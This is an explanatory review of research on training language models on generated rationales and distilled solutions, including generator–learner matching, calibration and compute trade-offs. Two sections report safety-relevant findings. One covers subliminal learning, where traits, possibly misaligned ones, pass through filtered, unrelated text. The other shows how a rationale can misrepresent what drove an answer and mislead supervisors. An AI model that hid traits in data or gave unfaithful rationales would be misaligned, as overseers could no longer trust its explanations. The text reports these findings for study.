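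Yeom and colleagues' remedy uses the failed attempts. The model still learns to write only the successful rationales, but it also learns to judge all of its attempts, with "no" as the target for the failures. This cut the calibration error on MATH from 0.376 to 0.108 for the three-billion-parameter Llama 3 and raised its accuracy by a point, but for Qwen3-1.7B the error rose from 0.101 to 0.297.

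Other experiments find overconfidence after repeated self-training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, 2025) reports that calibration error can rise steadily over the rounds, and that recalibrating at every round works best. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) suggests that the damage is shallow. Over five rounds, accuracy went from 57.3% to 56.7%, and the model remained nearly as good at giving its correct answers more confidence than its wrong ones, but its average confidence ended 4.9 points above its accuracy. Adjusting a single number, the temperature, can correct a general shift like this without changing which answers get the most confidence.

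### Traits carried by unrelated text

Text filters can also miss influences that the words don't express. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They filtered the output and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on it, and that copy became more likely to name the animal as its favourite. They also tested whether misaligned behaviour could be passed on this way, and whether code and chain-of-thought reasoning could transmit traits as the numbers had.

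Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) replicated the number experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, but the effect varied widely. A Qwen2.5-7B learner trained on numbers from a copy of the model told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its responses, compared with 0.06% for a learner trained on ordinary numbers. Chess moves also transferred preferences, though less strongly. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect, and Qwen became less likely to name some animals, such as elephants, after training on numbers meant to promote them. A simple classifier trained to tell one set of altered sequences from ordinary ones did barely better than chance, so a filter would have had little to detect. The researchers did not repeat the test with reasoning text.

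The effect seems to require that the two models share a base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen on numbers from OLMo, a model from a different family, and OLMo on numbers from Qwen. Across three animals in each direction, four of the six rates fell, and the largest increase was 1.3 percentage points. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner was trained only on its own outputs and the scores a judge model gave them. A trait could pass through the scores, but the experiments detected no transfer when the judge was built on another model.

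Self-generated rationales always meet the condition that the generator and learner share a base model. If a special prompt or earlier training has given the generator an unwanted trait, the learner could pick it up from rationales that never mention it, and a filter that checks only answers would not detect this.

How likely this is depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect in open models only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen learner named wolves in 50.4% of responses when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% when they left the system prompt empty, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. OpenAI doesn't disclose how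 its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation covers the original results with GPT-4.1. LoRA is common in work on rationales. The experiments on CREST, step-checking and EPICAR all used it.

### Reading a rationale to oversee a model

People who supervise a model may read its rationales to find out why it gave an answer, but an example from STaR shows that this can mislead them. The question was where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the reference answer was "train station". A model that had trained partly on examples with hints wrote that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, and then answered "train station". Zelikman and colleagues think it had learned that the final answer always matches the hint.

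Here the mismatch between the rationale and the answer shows that the answer came from the hint. If the hint had been "airport", the answer would still have come from it, but the same rationale would have looked like a good explanation. A rationale written to justify a given answer can be persuasive without having produced that answer.

The crowdworkers who preferred STaR's rationales to human ones knew which answer counted as correct, and ranked the explanations by how well they justified it. Their rankings measure how convincing the rationales were to people who already accepted the answer. They don't show whether the rationales would help a supervisor notice a wrong answer, which matters because supervisors often don't know the right one.

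To find out what an answer depends on, a supervisor has to change something and see whether the answer changes too. In Billy's case, the supervisor could remove the hint, or move it to another option, and ask again.

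## Eleven generators and five learners

An answer filter applies the same test to a rationale whichever model will learn from it. Yang, Lai and colleagues (*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, 2026) tested whether the same rationales suit different learners. Eleven reasoning models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters each solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems, drawn from MATH, olympiads and American competitions. The researchers fine-tuned five learners on each generator's solutions, making 55 pairings. The InstructRAG experiments had compared only two generators, an 8B and a 70B model.

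Each generator wrote three full sets of solutions. The researchers trained every learner separately on each set and averaged the results. They kept solutions with wrong answers in the training data. Depending on the generator, 78% to 86% of the checkable solutions were correct.

The learners were base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Yang and colleagues chose them so that earlier training in a different style would not interfere. A model that has already learned to follow instructions or reason at length might respond differently.

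The table shows results for two of the five learners. Scores are average percent accuracy on four sets of math problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500), with four attempts at each problem. Numbers in brackets are ranks within the column.

| Generator | Parameters (billions) | Generator's own score | Qwen-3-14B after training | Qwen-2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 30 | 92.3 (1) | 77.2 (2) | 50.0 (4) |
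| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 235 | 91.2 (2) | 71.8 (7) | 45.0 (8) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 91.1 (3) | 77.1 (3) | 47.3 (7) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 88.3 (4) | 66.7 (10) | 40.7 (10) |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 4 | 87.3 (5) | 76.8 (4) | 51.8 (3) |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 85.2 (6) | 77.4 (1) | 52.0 (1.5) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | 83.4 (7) | 69.5 (8) | 42.7 (9) |
| Qwen-3-8B | 8 | 82.5 (8) | 74.6 (5) | 52.0 (1.5) |
| Nemotron-Super | 49 | 82.3 (9) | 72.2 (6) | 48.3 (5) |
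| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 | 72.7 (10) | 54.1 (11) | 35.2 (11) |
| Magistral-Small | 24 | 71.0 (11) | 68.8 (9) | 47.6 (6) |

The best generator depends partly on the learner. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 47.3 after training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which itself scored 91.1, and 52.0 after training on solutions from Qwen-3-8B, a much smaller model that scored 82.5. Qwen-3-14B scored higher with DeepSeek-R1's solutions (77.1) than with Qwen-3-8B's (74.6).

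### Generator scores and learner scores

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 when the two are unrelated. For n generators, with d the difference between a generator's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For Qwen-3-14B, the squared differences between the generator's rank and the learner's rank add up to 112, so ρ = 1 − 672/1320 = 0.49. For Qwen-2.5-7B they add up to 209.5, so ρ = 1 − 1257/1320 = 0.05. Both figures were calculated for this reference from the scores in the table. Yang and colleagues report 0.49 and 0.13. The second figure probably differs because elsewhere in their paper Qwen-2.5-7B scores 47.8 with DeepSeek-R1 instead of the table's 47.3, which moves DeepSeek-R1 above Magistral-Small.

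If half a point in one cell can change a correlation that much, small differences between correlations mean little. With eleven generators and no real relationship, the correlation would still vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32. The correlations of 0.49 and 0.05 are therefore not clearly different from zero or from each other. The results for these two learners do show that a generator's score can be a poor guide to the results of training on its text. They don't show that larger learners benefit more from stronger generators, although they may appear to. The correlations for the other three learners are 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.24 for Qwen-3-4B and −0.04 for Qwen-2.5-3B. Llama 3.1 8B has the second-highest correlation of the five learners, even though it had the lowest score with every generator.

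Nine of the eleven generators also scored within a narrow range, between 82 and 93, so the comparison provides little evidence about much weaker generators. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the overall benefits of a stronger generator can outweigh a poor match with the learner.

The learners' results correlate much more strongly with each other than with the generators' scores. The last two columns of the table correlate at 0.79. Some generators evidently wrote better training text for almost any learner, but they were not the highest-scoring ones.

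### Model family and style

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of a generator's capability from the effects of its model family and writing style. The two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4 were the three worst generators for four of the five learners. Their solutions averaged 2,600 to 3,800 tokens, while those from the other generators averaged 8,800 to 13,100. Most of the learners were Qwen models, and each learner's best generator was also a Qwen model. This was true even for the Llama learner, so a shared family can't be the whole explanation.

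Even without the three generators that wrote briefly, the generator's score is an unreliable guide to the learner's score. Among the other eight, the correlation between the two is 0.48 with Qwen-3-14B as the learner and −0.22 with Qwen-2.5-7B.

Style can matter even when the generator stays the same. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to the same problems. Some of DeepSeek-R1's solutions took many more steps than their counterparts because they kept branching off to explore alternatives. Learners did better after the researchers removed these solutions from DeepSeek-R1's training set. Few of the removed solutions were among the longest, so the gain didn't come simply from cutting length.

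### Surprisal and rank

Yang and colleagues propose a way to predict, before any training, how well a set of rationales will suit a learner. The learner reads each rationale, and the method records two numbers for every token. The first is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the token:

$$s_k=-\log p_\theta(z_k\mid x,z_{<k})$$

The second is the token's rank r_k, its place in the learner's list of possible next tokens, where the most probable token has rank 1. When many continuations are reasonable, a token with a probability of only 8% may still rank third.

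Text to which the learner already assigns high probability teaches it little. Fine-tuning raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. At a probability of 0.99 that factor is 0.01, so the learner hardly changes. Unlikely text produces larger updates, but the learner may not be able to use it. If a token ranks 500th, training has to move it past hundreds of alternatives, and the rest of the rationale continues from a point the learner would almost never have reached by itself. Yang and colleagues therefore look for text with high surprisal and low rank numbers, which the learner is unlikely to write but still ranks near the top of its alternatives.

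Their measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, divides the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprisals:

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\sum_k \min(r_k,100)}{\sum_k s_k}$$

A lower ratio is better. The cap of 100 stops a few very strange tokens from dominating the sum. The table shows the calculation for three texts of three tokens each. The first two are invented, and the third is the phrase "Check no extra" from a solution by GPT-OSS-20B, measured with Qwen-2.5-7B.

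| Text | Ranks | Surprisals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 1, 1, 1 | 0.11, 0.22, 0.05 | 3 / 0.38 = 7.9 |
| Unexpected but plausible | 1, 2, 3 | 0.92, 1.90, 2.53 | 6 / 5.35 = 1.1 |
| "Check no extra" | 153, 504, 18 (capped at 100, 100, 18) | 7.28, 9.62, 4.91 | 218 / 21.81 = 10.0 |

It might seem more natural to compute a ratio for each token and average them. But when the learner is almost certain of a token, its surprisal is close to zero and the ratio explodes. In the real data, such averages ran into the tens of millions. Weighting each token's ratio by its surprisal solves the problem, and the weighted average is the same as the ratio of the sums:

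$$\frac{\sum_k s_k\,(r_k/s_k)}{\sum_k s_k}=\frac{\sum_k r_k}{\sum_k s_k}$$

The next table gives the averages for four generators, again as measured by Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Generator | Average surprisal | Average capped rank | Ratio | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 1.71 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.65 | 1.87 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.82 | 2.28 | 2.78 | 52.0 |
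| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 5.19 | 3.83 | 42.7 |

Surprisal alone puts Magistral-Small first, because its text is the most familiar. The ratio puts the two best generators first.

The ratio has little theoretical support, and Yang and colleagues say they have not found a framework for it. They simulated a learner with one dominant way of writing and one less common but still familiar way, and text written in the less common way got the lowest average ratio. They assumed that such text teaches best, and the simulation, which included no training, shows only that the ratio can identify it.

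### Predicting results and choosing text

For each learner, Yang and colleagues ranked the eleven generators by the ratio and compared this ranking with the learner's scores after training. The correlation averaged 0.86 over the five learners, in absolute value because a lower ratio goes with a higher score. Every other measure had a much weaker correlation. The average was 0.65 for a score based on length and the frequency of words such as "check" and "perhaps", 0.49 for average surprisal, 0.23 for the generator's own score and 0.01 for its number of parameters.

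The 0.86 correlation may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the details of the measure using the same 55 pairings. With a cap of 50 instead of 100, the correlation falls to 0.70. However, the ratio does more than identify generators that write briefly. Without GPT-OSS and Phi-4, its correlation with the results is still about 0.8 for both learners in the first table.

The ratio is also less specific to the learner than its purpose suggests. When the researchers calculated it with Qwen-3-14B and used those values for all five learners, the correlation was still 0.79. Most of its predictive power therefore comes from differences between rationales that can be measured with a single model.

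The researchers then used the ratio to choose generators. They took 200 rationales from each of six candidates and picked the two with the best ratios for each learner. The resulting scores averaged 48.3 across both picks and all five learners, compared with 48.7 for perfect choices and 45.7 for choosing the largest models. The ratio ranked Qwen-3-30B-Thinking first for every learner, which was correct for three of them. That model also had the highest math score of the six, so choosing by math score would have given the same first choice. The ratio did better than math scores on the second choice, which was usually DeepSeek-R1. Math scores would have put Qwen-3-235B-Thinking second, by a tenth of a point, and it gave worse results for every learner.

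Another test used the ratio to select one rationale for each problem from 33 candidates, three from each generator. The learners averaged 51.3, compared with 44.0 for random selection. Training every learner on QwQ-32B's solutions alone would have given 50.1. QwQ-32B wrote between 45% and 77% of the selected rationales. Adding an answer filter lowered the average to 50.7.

The amount of text could matter about as much as its source. Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.5 when trained on one full set from every generator, 55,000 rationales in all, compared with 28.5 on the 5,000 selected ones. That gain of 13.0 points is about as large as the 13.7-point gap between Llama's scores with its best and worst single generators. Qwen-3-14B did worse on the larger set, scoring 72.7 compared with 78.6.

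*Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) uses the learner to select text during generation. At each stage, the method keeps the candidate continuation to which the learner assigns the highest probability, and an answer filter then removes rationales with wrong answers. This helps avoid text that is too unfamiliar to the learner, but it can still select text that is too predictable. When Yang and colleagues selected finished rationales by low surprisal, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 46.4, only slightly above the 45.7 from random selection.

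### An outside test of the ratio

*LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the ratio on the rationales released by Yang and colleagues. The researchers used three learners and averaged each one's scores over three mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With one rationale per problem, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 50.9% when rationales were selected by the ratio and 48.4% when they were selected at random. The scores were 22.5% and 21.0%, respectively, for Llama 3.2 3B, and 32.4% and 32.8% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Scores on individual tests typically varied by two to four points when the researchers repeated the sampling, so these differences are weak evidence either way.

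Their own method, LARK, estimates how quickly the learner's loss would fall when training on each rationale. It scored 58.0%, 26.3% and 41.1% on the same three learners. It tends to choose text to which the learner assigns a lower probability. The average token probability was 0.28 in the rationales it selected and 0.45 across all candidates.

Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B on each generator's solutions separately and tested it on AMC problems. The GPT-OSS models and Phi-4 were among the best generators. Qwen-2.5-7B scored above 65% after training on their solutions, but below 55% after training on those from Magistral-Small or Nemotron-Super. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the GPT-OSS models and Phi-4 were the three worst generators for the same learner, behind Magistral-Small and Nemotron-Super. QwQ-32B was among the best in both studies.

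The two groups trained and scored their models differently. Yu and colleagues went through the data five times, at half the learning rate Yang and colleagues used for their ten passes. Yu and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right, which favours a model whose attempts vary, whereas Yang and colleagues averaged over attempts. Neither group tested which difference was responsible. A ranking of generators may therefore hold only for one way of training and testing the learner.

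### Can the learner finish the solution?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, measure suitability by what a learner can do with part of a rationale. They show it the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and have it write the rest four times. Prefix recovery is the share of these twelve attempts that reach the correct answer:

$$R=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{f}\sum_{k=1}^{4}V_{f,k}$$

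Here f is the fraction shown, and V is 1 if attempt k is correct and 0 otherwise.

They applied this to the same 1,000 solutions with three Qwen3 models. Half of the solutions were "fragile", meaning the smallest model had a low measured chance of success on them, and the other half were "robust". Solutions in the two halves were similar in length.

| Learner | All solutions (%) | Fragile (%) | Robust (%) |
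|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.0 | 48.0 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.5 | 72.5 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.9 | 84.8 | 99.1 |

A correct solution that one model can easily continue can thus be of little use to another. For the smallest model, the gap between robust and fragile solutions was 66 points when it was given a quarter of the solution, 49 at half and 23 at three quarters. It usually needed most of the reasoning in a fragile solution before it could finish.

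Some of the improvement with size may occur because larger models solve more problems unaided. The experiment can't separate out this effect because it has no condition in which the learner sees none of the solution. Li and colleagues also formed the two groups from solutions on which the smallest model did especially badly or especially well. Any other model would probably show less extreme results on them, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

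Li and colleagues then checked whether learners with uneven recovery gain more from distillation. Each learner trained to match the token probabilities of a larger Qwen3 model. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose by 4.3 points for the 0.6B learner and 2.6 points for the 1.7B learner. It did not change for the 4B learner and fell by 1.0 point for the 8B learner. This fits the idea that distillation helps most where a learner can't yet continue many correct solutions. But the researchers trained all the weights of the two smaller learners and used LoRA for the two larger ones, so size was not the only difference.

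They also examined whether the learner or the teacher determines which solutions cause difficulty. For every token, they compared two directions of change in the learner's predictions, one from imitating the written token and the other from matching the teacher's probabilities. If φ is the angle between these directions, the disagreement is (1 − cos φ)/2, which is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they are opposite. For the 0.6B learner, ranking the solutions by disagreement gave nearly the same order with a 4B teacher as with an 8B teacher (a correlation of 0.93). For the 1.7B learner, the correlation was 0.65. Which solutions were difficult depended largely on the learner. But the solutions were the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger generator would have written solutions that are harder to continue.

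### Learners and tasks beyond mathematics

Yang and colleagues trained only on mathematics problems, but they also tested their learners on GPQA. Learners trained on rationales selected by the ratio averaged 40.4% there, compared with 35.3% for random selection. They used only ordinary fine-tuning on finished text, so their results don't cover reinforcement learning or training on a teacher's probabilities.

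In *Tailoring the Curriculum*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) included commonsense and science questions. They fine-tuned eight learners from four model families on rationales by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their measure combines a reward model's judgment of the rationale's quality, how difficult the learner finds it, and how familiar the learner already is with good reasoning. Its average correlation with accuracy after training was 0.61, compared with 0.56 for quality alone, which ignores the learner. They searched for the formula that best matched these same results, so its true advantage may be smaller.

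Huang and colleagues report that weaker learners did best with difficult, high-quality rationales and stronger learners with moderately difficult ones, contrary to the usual advice to start with easy material. They suggest that weak learners mainly lack the habit of coherent reasoning, which hard examples bring out quickly, and that very hard examples may disrupt skills stronger learners already have.

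They also used the measure to select an eighth of the available rationales for Qwen2.5-3B. Compared with selecting by quality alone, this raised accuracy by 9.6 points on MATH and 2.2 on GSM8K. On the three sets of commonsense and science questions, the gains were only 0.2 to 1.4 points.

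## When a stronger generator gives better training data

Across the 55 pairings of generators and learners, a generator's own mathematics score poorly predicted how useful its solutions were as training data. Other experiments have found that a stronger generator hurts, makes little difference or helps a great deal. Their results differ largely because they hold different things fixed. Some use the same training problems for every generator, while others also include the extra problems that a better generator can solve. Some do not measure the learner's performance before training.

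### Larger generators of instruction data

Early evidence against the strongest generators came from instruction data, which pairs user requests with replies. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested twenty generators, the largest with 405 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the generators replied to the same 100,000 requests, and the researchers fine-tuned five learners with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set of replies. A GPT model then judged whether each trained learner's replies were better than those of a version of GPT-4. The table gives the learner's average win rate (%) on two benchmarks for seven of the generators.

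| Learner | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 5.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.6 | 14.9 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.8 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | 13.6 | 12.1 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 15.0 |

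Xu and colleagues call this the "Larger Models' Paradox". For four of the five learners, Gemma 9B gave better training data than Gemma 27B, Llama 70B better than Llama 405B, and Qwen 7B better than Qwen 32B. But Qwen 72B gave better data than both smaller Qwen models for every learner, so the larger model was not always worse. The Llama differences are also small. The 70B model led the 405B model by at most 0.7 points, and training one learner on four different samples of 80,000 requests gave scores with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The smaller Gemma's leads of 1.4 to 1.7 points for three of the learners are harder to attribute to chance.

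The researchers' explanation is that large models write text that is less compatible with a small learner. They measure this with L, the average surprisal of the replies for the learner. If r is the average rating that a reward model gives the replies, their predictor of a generator's usefulness is

$$\frac{r}{1+\beta L}$$

with β set to 3. Its rank correlation with the actual results averaged 0.889 over the five learners. The rating r alone had a correlation of 0.871, so the compatibility term added very little.

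GPT-4 was a surprisingly bad generator in a separate comparison, where the Minitron learner scored 5.7 after training on GPT-4's replies and 16.2 after training on Qwen 72B's. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge gave the learner trained on GPT-4's replies a low score because GPT-4 writes shorter replies. A preference for longer replies would not affect whether a learner solves a mathematics problem, and the researchers say it is uncertain whether the paradox extends to mathematics.

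### Small learners and strong reasoning

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied this question for mathematics in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They fine-tuned ten learners on solutions to problems from the MATH training set. They compared a 3B generator with a 72B generator, both from the Qwen2.5 family. They also compared Qwen2.5-32B, which writes short solutions, with QwQ-32B-Preview, which is the same size but writes long ones. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of eight of the learners on five sets of mathematics problems.

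| Learner | 3B generator | 72B generator | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.5 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.2 | 32.8 | 33.1 | 32.5 |
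| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.1 | 25.6 | 31.5 | 35.2 |

Learners with up to three billion parameters did better with short solutions, and larger learners did better with long ones. Generator size had a weaker effect. Only the three smallest learners did better with the 3B generator, and both 3B learners did slightly better with the 72B generator. One of the five test sets, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so a single answer there moves the average by 0.7 points, and the 1.5B learner's difference of 0.8 points is almost meaningless.

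Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack the mathematical knowledge to follow a strong model's solutions. In support, they found that long solutions were much less of a disadvantage for a 1.5B model specialized in mathematics than for a general model of the same size. They also found that the tokens that moved most in the learner's ranking after training were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

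The remedy was to mix long and short solutions. The 3B Qwen learner scored 45.9% when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, compared with 43.4% on short solutions alone and 40.3% on long ones alone.

### Checking the learner before training

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase re-examined these results in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. The "capacity gap" is the idea that distillation can fail when the generator is much more capable than the learner. They reran the mathematics experiments with the original code and data, but also tested each learner before training. The learners were recent models that had already been trained to follow instructions and could reason well, and in most cases training on any generator's solutions had lowered their accuracy. The original comparison had therefore mostly ranked generators by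 how much they lowered it.

The mixing result also depends on the number of weight updates. All runs went through the N examples twice, but the ordinary runs updated the weights after every two examples, giving N updates, while the mixed runs updated them after every twenty, giving N/10. Fewer updates did less damage to the learner. When Kajitsuka and colleagues gave a 7B learner the same number of updates in both conditions, training on the large generator's solutions alone matched or beat the corresponding mixture.

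The second issue was that Li and colleagues had kept only the training problems that both generators solved. This isolates the quality of the explanations, but it excludes problems that only the better generator can solve, which someone choosing a generator in practice would keep.

Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore ran new experiments on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of short reasoning tasks. They chose 15 tasks on which the generators' average accuracy was more than 30 points above the learners', so that the learners had plenty to learn. Most tasks had 150 training questions and 100 test questions. The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and all the learners were smaller. The accuracies below, in percent, are averages of the published task scores for each learner.

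| Learner | 14B generator, all its correct solutions | 72B generator, all its correct solutions | 14B generator, shared problems only | 72B generator, shared problems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.7 | 45.2 | 44.0 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.2 | 69.6 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 74.6 | 76.8 | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.4 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 79.2 |

When the training data included everything each generator solved, the three larger learners scored about two points higher with the 72B generator. When the data was limited to the same problems for both generators, that advantage disappeared on average. The smallest learner scored more than four points higher with the 14B generator in both cases. Most of these figures come from a single training run, and with about 1,460 test questions in all, a two-point difference for one learner could be due to chance.

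Kajitsuka and colleagues checked each task for a diagnostic pattern in which the weaker generator's data is better for the smallest learners, but its advantage shrinks or reverses as learners grow. For example, on Temporal Sequences, a task that asks when a person could have done something given their schedule, the 0.5B learner scored 78% with the 14B generator and 62% with the 72B one, while for the 3B and 7B learners the two generators gave scores within a point of each other. With these two generators, the pattern appeared in 8 of the 11 tasks where training reliably helped. It appeared in only 2 of 10 tasks when comparing short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B with long ones from QwQ, and in 1 of 5 when comparing Gemma 2 9B with Gemma 2 27B.

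The paper recommends choosing the better generator if it is much better at the task and training is known to help. This advice rests mainly on two tasks, Dyck Languages and Word Sorting. On Dyck Languages, which requires the learner to supply missing closing brackets, the 72B generator answered 61.2% of questions correctly and the 14B generator 31.6%, so the larger one supplied 90 training examples and the smaller one 49. Over three training runs, the 1.5B learner averaged 49.7% with the larger generator and 13.0% with the smaller. On Word Sorting, the larger generator supplied 101 examples and the smaller one 76.

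Restricting both generators to the same problems nearly closed these gaps. On Dyck Languages, the average difference between learners fell from 18.5 points to 3.25, and on Word Sorting it fell from 5 to 1.75. The stronger generator helped mainly by producing more correct examples, and there was little sign that its explanations were better.

### Training on proofs from two commercial models

A better generator helped much more in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026). The task is to prove that a Rust program meets its specification. The tool Verus checks the program, but it often needs hints, called proof annotations, that the model must write.

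The researchers first trained the learner, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on 6.9 million verified programs, most of them short. They then had a coding agent powered by Claude Sonnet 4.5 work on harder proofs, and recorded its reasoning, edits and the error messages it received. They kept the runs that ended in a verified proof and turned them into 4,557 training examples. For comparison, they repeated this second stage with OpenAI's o4-mini as the generator.

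The test consisted of 560 proof tasks from real software, including an operating system and a memory allocator. A task counted as solved if any attempt passed Verus. With debugging, the model could make up to 500 more attempts to correct its errors.

| Model | Solved in 100 attempts (%) | Solved with debugging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learner after the first stage only | 15 | 20 |
| Learner, then o4-mini data | 15 | 22 |
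| Learner, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 data | 39 | 49 |
| o4-mini itself | 15 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself | 46 | 54 |

Training on the Sonnet data more than doubled the learner's score, while training on the o4-mini data barely raised it. One likely reason is that Sonnet was far better at these proofs than the learner was before training, while o4-mini was no better.

The two sets may also have differed in size and content. Sonnet solved 871 of 2,000 programs on the first try, and a weaker model would presumably have produced fewer usable runs, but the researchers don't report how many examples o4-mini supplied. They say Sonnet's records were particularly informative about its reasoning and actions compared with those of other models they tried. The result supports choosing Sonnet for this job, but it doesn't show whether the advantage came from better reasoning, more examples or more informative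 records.

### Two generators of the same size

Chaganti (2026), in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, compared two generators of the same size, eight billion parameters. One was a Llama trained to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and the other was the ordinary instruction-following Llama 3.1. Each wrote a summary and five labels, such as tone and urgency, for about 400 news articles, and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 learner trained on the results. The learner saw only the finished summaries and labels, so the experiment tests the reasoning model's final outputs as training data, not its rationales.

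Three AI judges marked the summaries of 93 new articles against an eight-point checklist. The table shows the percentage of checks passed, the percentage of summaries with no unsupported claims, and the accuracy of the labels, which the judges also decided.

| Model | Checklist | No unsupported claims | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning generator | 88.6 | 96 | 67.7 |
| Ordinary generator | 68.8 | 96 | 67.8 |
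| Learner before training | 56.3 | 70 | 47.9 |
| Learner, reasoning generator | 75.1 | 73 | 55.3 |
| Learner, ordinary generator | 56.9 | 78 | 57.8 |

Training on the ordinary generator's summaries was no better than no training, while training on the reasoning generator's summaries raised the score by nearly 19 points. The learner trained on the reasoning generator's summaries included a specific takeaway in 68.5% of its own summaries, compared with 16.5% for the other learner. This difference accounts for just over a third of the gap in their checklist scores.

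The reasoning generator's advantage did not extend to accuracy about the source. Learners trained on its data made slightly more unsupported claims than the other generator's learners, though the difference could be chance. On the 22 shortest articles, 55% of their summaries were free of unsupported claims, compared with 74% for the other learners. One summary described a person's presidency as an "Obama-style conflict", though the article did not. Their labels also improved no more than the other learners' labels did, and the reasoning generator itself was no better at labelling. In each column, learners gained from a stronger generator only where that generator was better at the task.

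### Comparing generators at equal cost

All these comparisons test which generator's text is better, without accounting for the compute needed to generate it. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal et al., 2024) compares drawing a few solutions from a strong model with drawing many from a weak one, using the same amount of compute.

Writing one token takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to the number of parameters P. If T is the average length of a solution, the same budget buys

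$$\frac{n_{\text{small}}}{n_{\text{large}}}=\frac{P_{\text{large}}\,T_{\text{large}}}{P_{\text{small}}\,T_{\text{small}}}$$

times as many solutions from the small model. Bansal and colleagues used Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, so with solutions of equal length the smaller one produces three for every one from the larger. They found that the smaller model's larger set covered more of the problems and contained more varied solutions to each, but that more of its correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. Learners trained on the smaller model's solutions nevertheless generally did better.

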